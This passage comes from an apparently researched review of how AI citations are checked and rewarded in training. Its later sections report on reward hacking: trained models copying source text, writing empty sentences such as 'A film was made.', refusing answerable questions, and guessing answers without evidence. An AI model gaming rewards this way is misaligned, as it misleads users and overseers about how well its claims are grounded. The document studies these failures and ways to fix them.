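Gao and colleagues measured this problem by having people judge the same citations and give credit for partial support. ALCE agreed with these judges on 85% of recall judgements and 78% of precision judgements. The judges accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE flagged as irrelevant. The researchers also asked ChatGPT to recognize partial support, but it performed poorly.

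Checkers that read one source at a time have the opposite problem with claims that need several passages. ALCE joins the cited passages before checking them. MiniCheck tests each document separately and accepts the claim if any document supports it, so it would reject Harrison's age even if the model cited both passages. A developer could join the documents for MiniCheck too, but its test data rarely required combining information from different documents, so there is little evidence of how well this would work.

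### What an entailment test leaves out

*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that entailment is too narrow a test of a citation. In one of its examples, a model cites the script of a science fiction film for the statement that Newton's first law establishes the concept of inertia. The script supports the statement, so an entailment checker gives the citation the full score, although a physics book would be more credible and informative.

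They also object that some sentences don't need a citation. A sentence may repeat the user's question, report that the model found no answer, or draw a conclusion from earlier sentences. Human annotators attributed 13% of the statements in the researchers' dataset to something other than the retrieved passages. By this standard, the sentence about Harrison's age arguably needs no citation, because it follows from the two before it. ALCE gives such a sentence a recall of 0 if it has no citation.

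The researchers' own metric uses a model to identify where each statement came from. For statements that rest on retrieved passages, it then lists edits that would improve the citations, such as removing a misleading source or adding a more credible one, and uses these edits to estimate a rating from 1 to 5. The ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.73, compared with 0.41 for ALCE-style recall.

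That comparison somewhat favours the new metric, because the human raters followed the same guidelines that it uses. Much of the gain also comes from using a stronger judge, since an existing metric that measures recall with GPT-4o instead of an entailment model already reached 0.61. The argument about uncited sentences is convincing, but combining credibility and support in one rating makes a low score harder to interpret. The list of edits is more useful because it shows whether the problem is a weak source or a passage that doesn't establish the claim.

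Choi and colleagues instead use the citations that human authors chose as the standard. They took 130 excerpts from computer science papers, each with one citation removed, and had an agent search for the missing paper. The agent's best version found the original 68.1% of the time, close to the 69.2% that people managed. This standard can be too strict, because another paper may fit equally well. When they also counted alternatives that expert annotators considered at least as strong, the figure rose to 71.6%.

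Choi and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the papers that researchers had cited and asked whether each citation was right. It accepted only 16% to 17% of them after reading the abstract and 36% to 38% after reading the full text, though it never accepted a wrong one. They attribute the rejections to the model's limited knowledge of the field, which makes it reject a paper over small differences in terminology. Some rejections may also occur because researchers often cite a paper to credit the origin of a method, even if no passage in it establishes the claim in the citing sentence.

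### Strict and lenient checkers

Goo and colleagues compared five checkers on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages. The checkers included AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge attribution; RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems; and OpenScholar, a research assistant with its own citation check.

| Checker | Good citations accepted | Bad citations rejected |
|---|---|---|
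| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa (an entailment model) | 25% | 97% |

On the same AI-written research answers, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient checker to about 18% with the strictest. The checkers mostly agreed on which citations were good, but 60% to 80% of the citations flagged by one checker passed another. A published rate of unsupported citations therefore means little unless the reader knows which checker produced it.

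Goo and colleagues attribute much of the difference to strict checkers rejecting good citations. This is plausible, but the error rates in the table don't apply to the research answers. If DeBERTa had accepted only 25% of good citations there, it would have flagged at least three quarters of them, not 18%.

A checker's catch rate also depends on how hard the bad citations are to spot. The researchers set a threshold at which AttrScore-3B caught 90% of bad citations when the bad examples were unrelated passages from the same papers. At the same threshold, it caught only 37% when the passages were on the right topic but didn't support the claim. Developers therefore need to measure error rates on the kind of citations their own system produces.

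This affects how to read the results of *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026), which is unrelated to the answer-writing method of the same name. Four models answered 500 medical questions using abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and a DeBERTa entailment model checked each citation. With three or five abstracts per question, only 27% to 41% of citations passed. Giving the models the correct documents improved the answers but barely improved how well the citations supported them. Ma and colleagues conclude that much of the problem lies in how models attach citations, rather than in the search.

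A strict checker could produce the same pattern. If it accepted only a quarter of good citations, as the DeBERTa model in the table did, it would report 25% support for an answer with perfect citations, and better documents wouldn't raise that figure. The two studies may have used different versions of DeBERTa, so this doesn't refute the conclusion. Human labels for a sample of the medical answers would show how much of the low figure comes from the checker.

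A judge model can have a high overall score and still tend toward one kind of error. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested a model that judges whether a source exists, not whether it supports the claim. The model agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 citations, but its typical mistake was to label a real source as fabricated.

### Similar scores, opposite errors

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (July 2026), Leung, Lumer and colleagues published a benchmark that measures both kinds of error for eight large models. They put deliberate errors into about 60% of the claims in a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes. One altered claim cites a calculus textbook and describes a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, as a finite sum. The textbook covers the topic but defines the series as an infinite sum, so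 the citation is relevant but doesn't support the claim.

The report contains 624 claim-citation pairs. Six language models judged whether each cited page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. A human reviewer then checked all their verdicts and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. Only 115 of the citations supported their claims, so many of the unaltered claims also had poor citations.

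The eight judges had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.75 for support, too close together to show that any one was better. For a judge, F1 combines the share of accepted citations that are good with the share of good citations that it accepts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of good citations accepted, $FP$ the number of bad citations accepted and $FN$ the number of good citations rejected. Because the formula adds $FP$ and $FN$ together, it hides which error is more common. The published rates for two OpenAI models imply these counts:

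| Judge | F1 | Good citations rejected, of 115 | Bad citations accepted, of 509 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 21 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 54 | 12 |

GPT-OSS-120B rejected almost half of the good citations but accepted very few bad ones. GPT-5.4-mini accepted most of the good ones, but 43% of the citations it accepted were bad. Leung and colleagues conclude that judges mainly err by rejecting good citations, because the judges caught at least 86% of even the subtlest deliberate errors. That conclusion fits GPT-OSS-120B well but not GPT-5.4-mini, which accepted more than three bad citations for every good one it rejected.

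All eight judges marked fewer pages as relevant than the human-reviewed labels did. This may be partly because the rubric's test for relevance was whether the page provided "supporting information for the claims", which overlaps with the separate question about support. Judges often disagreed about pages that were on topic but contradicted the claim.

More expensive judges were not reliably more accurate, even though the most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 for support overall, but GPT-5.4-mini was ahead on the harder cases, where the six labelling models had disagreed. The benchmark covers a single report, and two of the eight judges had helped produce the labels, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

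### When the judge sets the reward

The direction of a judge's errors matters more when its verdicts train a policy. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for each citation that the judge accepts, takes away 1 point for each that it rejects, and gives nothing for a claim without a citation. With the error rates above, the average rewards are:

| Judge | Good citation | Bad citation | No citation |
|---|---|---|---|
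| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.63 | −0.72 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.06 | −0.95 | 0 |

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the policy gets almost no reward for citing a good source. If the penalty for a rejected citation were 1.5 points instead of 1, a good citation would lose 0.17 points on average, and the policy would do better by not citing at all. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and the same 1.5-point penalty, a good citation would still gain 0.54 points on average.

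The lenient judge, GPT-5.4-mini, accepted about 14% of bad citations. If its mistakes were random, it would accept at least one of 16 bad citations 91% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-OSS-120B. Mistakes are usually not random, which makes the problem worse. If the judge regularly accepts one kind of bad citation, a policy that learns to produce that kind could earn close to the full point each time.

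Gao and colleagues saw a mild form of this without any training. They used best-of-n selection, sampling four ChatGPT answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On their factual questions, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points but the human score by only 4.6. On broader questions from the ELI5 forum, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points. Selection improved the citations, but it also favoured answers that the checker overrated.

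Leung and colleagues did not train a policy, so the effects of their judges' errors on training remain a prediction. A developer who knows both error rates can still choose a sensible penalty. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, a good citation earns a positive reward on average only if the penalty is below about 1.1 points. With GPT-5.4-mini, the limit is about 4.5 points. Neither limit can be calculated from F1 alone. Both can shift during training because the policy starts to write different citations, which may change the judge's error rates.

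## Reinforcement learning with citation rewards

Many developers train search agents, models that run their own searches and open web pages, without scoring citations. They use questions with short, known answers, and the agent earns 1 point if its final answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can earn this outcome reward without finding most of the evidence.

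One of their questions describes a charity, a hospital it supports, the hospital's city, a bus depot there, a nearby highway and a scenic road that used to be part of the highway. It asks which body took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent trained only on outcomes never identified the charity or the hospital, and in its reasoning it considered both Ottawa and St. Paul as the city. It recognized the road anyway, cited Wikipedia and correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission". Its outcome reward is 1 point, the same as for an agent that established every link.

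Another question asks for the nationality of a journalist whom a spy helped research a novel. After 37 rounds the same agent had not identified the spy, so it guessed "American" and cited a page about the novelist David Ignatius. The page shows that Ignatius is American, but the journalist was Godfrey Blunden, an Australian. If Blunden had been American, the guess would have earned full marks.

### Statements, citations and connections

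The obvious remedy is to reward the evidence as well as the answer. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang et al., 2024) did this early on. It scored parts of an answer separately, which worked better than giving the whole answer one score on almost every measure and dataset.

Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to search agents with a method called Citation-aware Rubric Rewards. A rubric here is one short statement that a good answer should establish. Before training starts, a language model splits each question into such statements and replaces every unknown name with a placeholder. A simplified version for the question about the road might be:

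1. E1 raises money for three health organizations, including E2.
2. E2 occupied the site of a former religious college in the city E3.
3. A bus depot in E3 gives access to the highway E4.
4. The road E5 was once part of E4.
5. Oversight of E5 passed to E0 in the early 1970s.

E0 always stands for the final answer. A judge model looks for the name the agent's answer gives each placeholder. A statement is kept only if the answer names every placeholder in it. The agent that took the shortcut named only the highway, the road and the commission, so the first three statements would be dropped.

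A program then collects what the agent saw of the pages it cites, including search snippets, opened text and keyword matches. The judge decides whether this material fully supports each remaining statement. The program takes at most 20 pages, so an agent gains nothing by citing hundreds.

Finally, the supported statements have to connect to the answer. Two statements are linked if they share a name, and a program follows these links outward from E0. Suppose an agent named a real charity and a real hospital in Montreal, with good citations for both. The first two statements would then have support, but no supported statement would link Montreal to the highway, so they would earn nothing. The rubric reward is the share of statements that pass all three checks:

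$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\text{statements named, supported and connected}}{\text{all statements}}$$

If the judge accepts its Wikipedia citations, the shortcut answer scores 2/5, or 0.4.

This reward covers only what the question mentions, so an agent can add a false claim about the road's length without lowering its reward. The judge also reads all the cited pages together, so a citation attached to the wrong sentence still counts. The checkers in the previous section compare each claim with its own citations and would catch both mistakes, though they also make errors.

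### Mixing the rubric score with the outcome

Zhang and colleagues add the rubric reward to GRPO and call the result C-GRPO. The reward for answer $i$ is:

$$R_i = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{outcome},i} + \alpha\,R_{\text{outcome},i}\,\hat{R}_{\text{rubric},i}$$

Here $\hat{R}_{\text{rubric},i}$ is the answer's rubric reward divided by the highest in its group, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. A correct answer with no evidence earns 0.7, a correct answer with the best evidence in the group can earn 1, and a wrong answer earns 0 whatever it cites.

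The table gives the reward and advantage for four invented answers to a question with ten statements. The advantage determines how strongly GRPO reinforces or discourages an answer. Answer A is correct and establishes six of the statements. Answer B is a correct guess with no citations. Answer C is wrong, but it names something that fits nine of the statements and cites good pages for them. Answer D is wrong and has no citations.

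| Answer | Outcome only | Outcome plus rubric reward | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, 6 of 10 | 1 → +1.00 | 1.6 → +1.27 | 0.9 → +1.23 |
| B: correct guess, 0 of 10 | 1 → +1.00 | 1.0 → +0.22 | 0.7 → +0.74 |
| C: wrong, 9 of 10 | 0 → −1.00 | 0.9 → +0.04 | 0 → −0.98 |
| D: wrong, 0 of 10 | 0 → −1.00 | 0 → −1.53 | 0 → −0.98 |

With the outcome reward alone, GRPO reinforces the guess (B) as strongly as the researched answer (A). Adding the two rewards nearly removes the incentive to guess, but it also makes the wrong answer C slightly more likely. C-GRPO gives both wrong answers negative advantages and still favours A over B. It still reinforces the guess, because with two wrong answers in the group, any correct answer scores above average.

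If all four answers had been correct, the outcome reward would have given no training signal, whereas C-GRPO would still have rewarded the better-supported ones more. But because C-GRPO divides by the group's best score, a correct answer that establishes only one statement in ten still gets the whole bonus if it is the best in its group.

### What the rubric reward changed

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 2,234 synthetic questions. Each model first learned to search by imitating 832 examples. The table shows the larger model's percent accuracy on four benchmarks of difficult search questions, with a limit of 128,000 tokens per question. E-GRPO, an earlier method, gives partial credit for a wrong answer if the model found some of the right intermediate names.

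| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| + GRPO, outcome only | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| + E-GRPO | 18.5 | 24.0 | 55.7 | 55.3 |
| + C-GRPO | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

C-GRPO beat outcome-only GRPO by 6.0 points on average, and by 8.0 for the smaller model. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the length used in training, the advantage shrank to 2.6 points for the larger model and 5.1 for the smaller.

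This pattern fits the shortcut explanation. At 64,000 tokens, outcome-only training raised the larger model's average from 29.3% to 35.6%. At 128,000 tokens, the model scored 37.0%, slightly below the 37.6% from imitation alone, perhaps because it had learned to stop early and could not use the extra tokens. The number of searches and page visits per question also kept falling late in outcome-only training but rose with C-GRPO. On the question about the road, the C-GRPO agent took 41 rounds instead of 21 and identified the charity, the hospital and the city, which was Kingston, Ontario.

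The evidence improved less than the accuracy figures might suggest. On a set of BrowseComp questions with about ten statements each, the C-GRPO agent established and connected an average of 5.2 statements per question, compared with 4.0 for the outcome-only agent and 4.5 for the agent before reinforcement learning. About half of the statements still had no connected evidence behind them.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method from the smaller model's training. These are averages over the four benchmarks at 128,000 tokens:

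| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full C-GRPO | 36.6% |
| Without the check for names | 34.3% |
| Without the connection check | 31.9% |
| Rubric bonus for wrong answers too | 27.1% |
| Outcome reward only | 28.7% |
| Imitation only | 30.3% |

Without the connection check, agents learned to collect facts that satisfied individual statements but were unrelated to the answer. Giving wrong answers the bonus did more harm than dropping the rubric reward. Early in training, most answers are wrong or too long, so a wrong answer with decent citations often scores above its group's average, as C did in the invented example.

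None of these versions removes only the citation check. The experiments show that the combined method works, but they can't separate the value of citing good pages from the value of naming every link in the chain. The judge seems dependable on this material. It agreed with human reviewers on 97.7% of names and 95.1% of statements, although the reviewers looked at only ten answers.

### What other rewards pay for

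Splitting a question into statements works for puzzles with one answer, but a research report has no such structure. For reports, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, build the training question and its rubric together from retrieved documents, then add smaller terms:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{layout}}$$

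A judge model gives each claim a recall of 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and a precision of 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if it isn't. These are combined into an F1 score, so a claim whose source is relevant but only partly supports it scores 0.67. A factual claim without a citation scores 0, and a sentence that doesn't need one scores 1. $\overline{F_1}$ is the average of these scores. The judge is fairly lenient, because its instructions count a claim as fully supported when the source supports "most information" in it.

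The layout term rewards citations that point to retrieved text, cover more than a few words, are spread evenly through the answer and draw on at least six sources. An answer that cites six real but irrelevant sources at even intervals could therefore earn up to 0.4 of the citation reward, or 0.08 of the total. An answer that needs only one official document also earns less than one that needs six sources, however good the document is.

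Citation precision on a benchmark of scientific questions rose from 83.9% to 91.5% during reinforcement learning, and recall from 61.4% to 72.2%. Zhu and colleagues' ablations changed the rubrics but kept the mix of rewards fixed, so they don't show how much the citation reward contributed to these gains.

A reward can avoid the judge's errors if the developer already knows which documents are relevant. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, use this approach in CRAFT, a method for questions that come with a fixed set of documents, some useful and some distracting. The model lists the documents it will rely on before it starts reasoning, and a program compares the list $\mathcal{E}$ with the right one $\mathcal{S}^*$:

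$$R_{\text{gold}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathcal{E} = \mathcal{S}^* \\ 0.5 & \text{if they overlap but differ} \\ 0 & \text{if they don't overlap} \end{cases}$$

The full reward adds this term to three others with equal weight: format, answer correctness, and a judge's view of whether the reasoning is consistent and supported by its sources. The middle level is crude. If two of ten documents are relevant, a model gets 0.5 whether it lists one of them or all ten. Only the perfect list scores higher, so a policy that can't yet find it has little reason to drop distractors.

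Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, penalize excess citations directly. Their models answer questions about tables and cite individual cells for each step of reasoning:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{support}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{parsimony}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of cited cells that exist in the table, and an entailment model scores how well the cited cells support the step. A step that cites up to three cells gets the full parsimony score. Beyond three, the score falls steadily, reaching 0 at eight cells. The format term subtracts 1 point if a program can't read the output. On a question about the dates of a concert tour, the model trained only by imitation cited 15 cells in one step, while the RSAT model cited one per step. Without the parsimony term, models typically cited five or six cells per step instead of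 one or two.

Removing the support term had a much larger effect. The average support score fell from 0.98 to 0.12 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.97 to 0.03 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The models still cited real cells, and only a few at a time, but those cells rarely supported the reasoning. This is good evidence that rewarding a model for citing a few real cells does not make it cite cells that support its reasoning. However, the same entailment model supplied both the reward and the test score, so the high scores may partly reflect text that suits that model.

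These rewards all score the first version of an answer. In *FineRef*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a cited answer, label each citation as correct, mismatched or irrelevant to the question, and then write a corrected answer. The reward has a part for each stage:

- The labels earn +1 for each correct one and −1 for each wrong one, averaged over the citations.
- The first answer and the correction each earn +1 if their citation and answer scores both pass set thresholds, and −1 otherwise.
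- The correction earns another +1 if both scores at least match those of the first answer, and −1 otherwise.

Because a tie is enough, the model could earn the last point by copying its first answer, but in practice it revised. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, correction raised citation F1 from 77.4% to 84.7% and the share of expected short answers from 38.6% to 43.1%. Removing the reward for improvement lowered citation F1 by 3.6 points. Peng and colleagues used different support checkers for training and testing, which makes their gains more convincing than RSAT's.

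A model can also label how a source supports each sentence. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model label each link to a source sentence as quotation, compression (a summary) or inference. The reward combines similarity to a reference answer with an F1 score for the links. A link counts as correct only if the document, the sentence and the label all match the reference. For example, George Harrison's age when an album was released is an inference from his birth date and the release date. If the model cites both source sentences but labels one link a quotation, only one of the two links is correct, and the F1 is 0.5.

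This reward gives no credit for an equally good source sentence that the reference omits. Wei and colleagues found that models handle quotation well but inference poorly. Quotations are the most common type in their dataset, so the models were also trained on more of them. The gap matters because readers can check a quotation at a glance, but checking an inference takes some work.

### What laboratories disclose

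The most open account from an AI laboratory is of DR Tulu, a research agent with 8 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) list a citation reward separate from the rewards for format and searching. They also released the code, data and model. Zhu and colleagues adapted their citation reward from DR Tulu.

The main reward in DR Tulu comes from rubrics that a language model keeps updating by comparing the policy's latest answers. The rubric-writing model can also write negative rubrics for bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision. The developers thus expected the policy to exploit the citation reward.

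Zhu and colleagues' comparison suggests that improving one reward term can also worsen another. Between 1,000 and 1,900 training steps, DR Tulu's rubric score on the scientific benchmark rose from 84.8% to 89.6%, but its citation precision fell from 90.6% to 88.6% and its citation recall from 76.1% to 73.7%.

*Chaining the Evidence* is also linked to a commercial laboratory, since its first author did the work as an intern at Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. The paper gives the full formula and releases the code, but it doesn't say whether Zhipu trains its own products this way. OpenAI's shopping research announcement, discussed earlier, gives no formula.

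### Whether citation rewards cost accuracy

Most evidence so far suggests that training a model to justify its answers doesn't make it answer fewer questions correctly, even though some of the training goes into citations. Huang and colleagues found that citation recall and precision rose while correctness stayed level or improved. C-GRPO and FineRef improved both answers and evidence.

RSAT is the cleanest test because its ablation removes only the support term. Without that term, the Qwen model's answer score rose from 0.619 to 0.635 and the Llama model's fell from 0.647 to 0.638. With 500 test questions, neither change is large enough to show that the term helps or hurts accuracy. Including it improved support by far more than it could have reduced accuracy.

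When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without the judge's reward, its share of exactly correct answers fell by 1.6 to 2.0 points in every comparison, so rewarding sound reasoning helped a little. They did not remove the citation reward alone, but one version of CRAFT drops both it and the list of documents. The version with citations did better than this one by 0.3 to 1.6 points across three benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model, and by 1.9 to 9.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with citations, by 5.7 to 9.3 points, perhaps because listing the right documents is too much extra work for a model that small.

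The weight of the citation term, $\alpha$, also affects accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.5, the smaller model's average accuracy fell from 36.6% to 32.4%. On GAIA it fell from 50.2% to 42.4%, below the model's score of 46.0% before any reinforcement learning.

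## How models exploit citation rewards

A model can raise its citation reward without improving its citations, a problem researchers call reward hacking. The method depends on what the reward measures. If it measures whether the cited passage supports a sentence, the easiest way to score well is to copy a sentence from the passage.

### Why copying pays

*Copying Is Not Grounding* examines the simplest reward for support, the share of an answer's sentences that a support checker accepts. Suppose the model copied $n_c$ of an answer's $n$ sentences from the retrieved passages and worded the other $n_a$ itself. The paper calls the latter authored sentences. If the checker accepts a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and a share $s_a$ of the authored ones, the reward is:

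$$R = \frac{n_c s_c + n_a s_a}{n}$$

Let $\rho = n_c/n$ be the share of sentences that the model copied. The authored share is then $1-\rho$, so:

$$R = \rho\, s_c + (1-\rho)\, s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

The reward rises with $\rho$ as long as the checker accepts copied sentences more often than ones the model writes itself, even if the reliability of the model's own writing, $s_a$, doesn't improve.

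Human labels indicate roughly how large the effect is. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the errors, 12.2% of authored sentences were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones, so $s_a$ is 0.878 and $s_c$ is 0.981. With 40% of sentences copied, the expected reward is 0.878 + 0.4 × 0.103, or about 0.92. With 70% copied, it is about 0.95. GRPO can magnify this small gain.

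A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words fall within runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, so a copied sentence can still contain errors in its remaining words.

The formula holds the support rates fixed, but they vary in real answers, so the researchers sampled eight answers per question from four models. For every model and dataset, answers that copied more tended to earn higher rewards, and picking the highest-scoring of the eight increased copying. Best-of-n selection can thus favour copying before any training.

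These answers had no citation markers, so the reward measured support from all the retrieved passages together. A reward for individual citations creates the same incentive to copy, because a sentence copied from passage 2 with a citation to passage 2 will almost always pass. The judge's instructions can strengthen this incentive. Zhu and colleagues, for example, tell their citation judge that in a fully supported claim, the statement and the source text are "almost identical". *Copying Is Not Grounding* also cites an earlier study of AI search engines, in which more precise citations were associated with more copying and lower ratings for usefulness.

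### From 74 words to 14

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to raise this reward. The table shows results for its answers to ASQA's ambiguous factual questions. All figures except word counts are percentages. "Empty" is the share of supported authored sentences that the checker would also accept after reading only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. "Exact match" is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response.

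| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words | Empty | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers got much worse. The model copied nearly twice as much of its text, and 81% of its answers contained no sentences of its own. Because the reward is a proportion, a single copied sentence can earn the maximum reward, and the model gains nothing by adding more information.

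Llama-3.1-8B exploited the reward differently. After the same training, it copied less than 5% of its text but often wrote vague sentences such as "A song was released." and "A film was made." Its reward was 99.8%, but its exact match was 0.5%.

### Penalties that moved the problem

A common defence is a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from the original model. With this penalty, Qwen3.5-9B's copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled, answers became shorter, and more of the sentences it wrote itself were empty.

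The researchers argue that no penalty strength would remove the incentive. With penalty weight $\beta$, the best possible policy gives an answer $y$ a probability proportional to:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. For any value of $\beta$, the formula favours answers with a higher $R$, including those that get it by copying. A larger $\beta$ weakens the incentive to copy but also weakens any real improvement. The researchers tested only one non-zero value, so a different one might still give a better compromise.

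They also tried to directly cancel the benefit of copying by subtracting a penalty proportional to the share of copied words. They set its weight to 0.071, the difference between $s_c$ and $s_a$ in the model's own samples. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. A refusal such as "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question" copies nothing, and the checker usually accepted these refusals as supported. Many were unjustified, because across all the models and datasets, a judge model found that the passages at least partly answered the question in 47% of refusals by models trained with the copy penalty.

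Copying also increased with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher reward. Even when the two answers in each pair contained almost equal amounts of copying, training on them raised the copied share from 38.8% to 44.9%. One reason may be that the checker accepts text more often when it resembles the passages. It accepted 91% of the authored sentences closest to the passages in wording and 75% of those furthest away.

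### Credit for authored sentences

The paper's proposed fix, Authored-Sentence Credit, is the multiplied reward mentioned earlier. It multiplies each sentence's scores on three tests:

- **Copying**: the sentence scores 0 if at least half of its words are copied, and 1 otherwise.
- **Emptiness**: the checker reads the question instead of the passages. If it accepts the sentence anyway, the sentence scores 0, and otherwise 1.
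- **Support**: the checker reads the passages and gives a probability $p$ that they support the sentence. The score is $\max\{0,\ 1 - \ln p / \ln 0.5\}$.

The support score is 0 when $p$ is 0.5 or less, 0.58 when $p$ is 0.75, and 0.85 when $p$ is 0.9. The policy therefore receives more reward for sentences to which the checker assigns a high $p$ than for those just above 0.5.

The method also changes which scores GRPO compares. Normally, GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Suppose one answer has two supported authored sentences and a copied one, and another has two supported authored sentences and an unsupported one. The support reward is 1 for the first answer and 2/3 for the second. Authored-Sentence Credit instead compares all six sentences with one another. If each supported authored sentence earns full credit, the advantages are:

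| Sentences | GRPO with support reward | Authored-Sentence Credit |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, two authored and supported | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| First answer, copied | +1.00 | −1.41 |
| Second answer, two authored and supported | −1.00 | +0.71 |
| Second answer, unsupported | −1.00 | −1.41 |

GRPO with the support reward makes the copied sentence more likely and two good sentences less likely. The researchers found this pattern in real samples too. Of the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would make 72% of the copied ones more likely, along with 76% of the authored, non-empty ones that the passages supported.

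They tested the method on four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and on five datasets, three of which were not used in training. The next table shows averages over the datasets for Qwen3.5-9B. The "sentence reward" scores each sentence separately but checks only for support.

| Training | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Text copied | Refusals |
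|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 23% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 80% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 12% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty had the lowest error rate only because the model rarely answered. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, Authored-Sentence Credit reduced the error rate (by a median of 38%) and increased the number of supported authored sentences (by a median of 46%). Copying, empty sentences and refusals also fell in every combination.

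Each part of the method seems to matter. When the researchers removed the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B copied more than it had before training. When they removed the emptiness test, the model's error rate on ExpertQA, a dataset of questions written by experts, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

These error rates come from a judge model, but human annotators also found an improvement. For Llama-3.1-8B on questions from the ELI5 forum, they marked 33.2% of the original model's authored sentences as unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the trained model's. That is a drop of about 25%, smaller than the 38% drop the judge measured for the same model and dataset.

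Readers may notice little difference in whole answers. Two judge models rated the trained models' answers about equal to those of the original models. Human annotators preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original model's in 12, with no preference in the rest. Still, the two judge models preferred the answers from Authored-Sentence Credit to those from every other method.

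### What the method leaves unsolved

A policy can pass the copy test by changing a few words in every run of five. The researchers looked for these close paraphrases and found fewer after training in 17 of the 20 combinations. But the checker still scores text higher when it resembles the passages, so longer training or a more capable model could bring the problem back.

The trained models also refuse too rarely, because a refusal earns no credit if the checker finds it empty or unsupported. They answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly declined. On those questions, the trained models' answers won only 32% of the judge's comparisons with the refusals, counting ties as half. The researchers suggest combining their method with a reward for justified refusals.

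The weaker models still make many errors after training. On ExpertQA, a quarter of the sentences the smallest Llama model wrote were unsupported.

Authored-Sentence Credit also doesn't test whether the model relied on the passages. A sentence written from memory can earn full credit if a passage happens to confirm it. "Authored" refers to the sentence's wording, not the source of its information.

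### The case for copying

Copying is a fault only if the reader wanted something other than quotations. A quotation is easy to verify because the reader can search for it in the source, which is why GopherCite's developers forced their model to quote exactly. In law and medicine, a paraphrase can also change the meaning of a carefully worded rule. According to RAGTruth's human labels, copied sentences had about a sixth as many errors as sentences that models wrote in their own words. *Copying Is Not Grounding* mentions a method that trains models to copy more so that they invent less. It also accepts that ordinary support rewards suit applications that need verbatim quotations.

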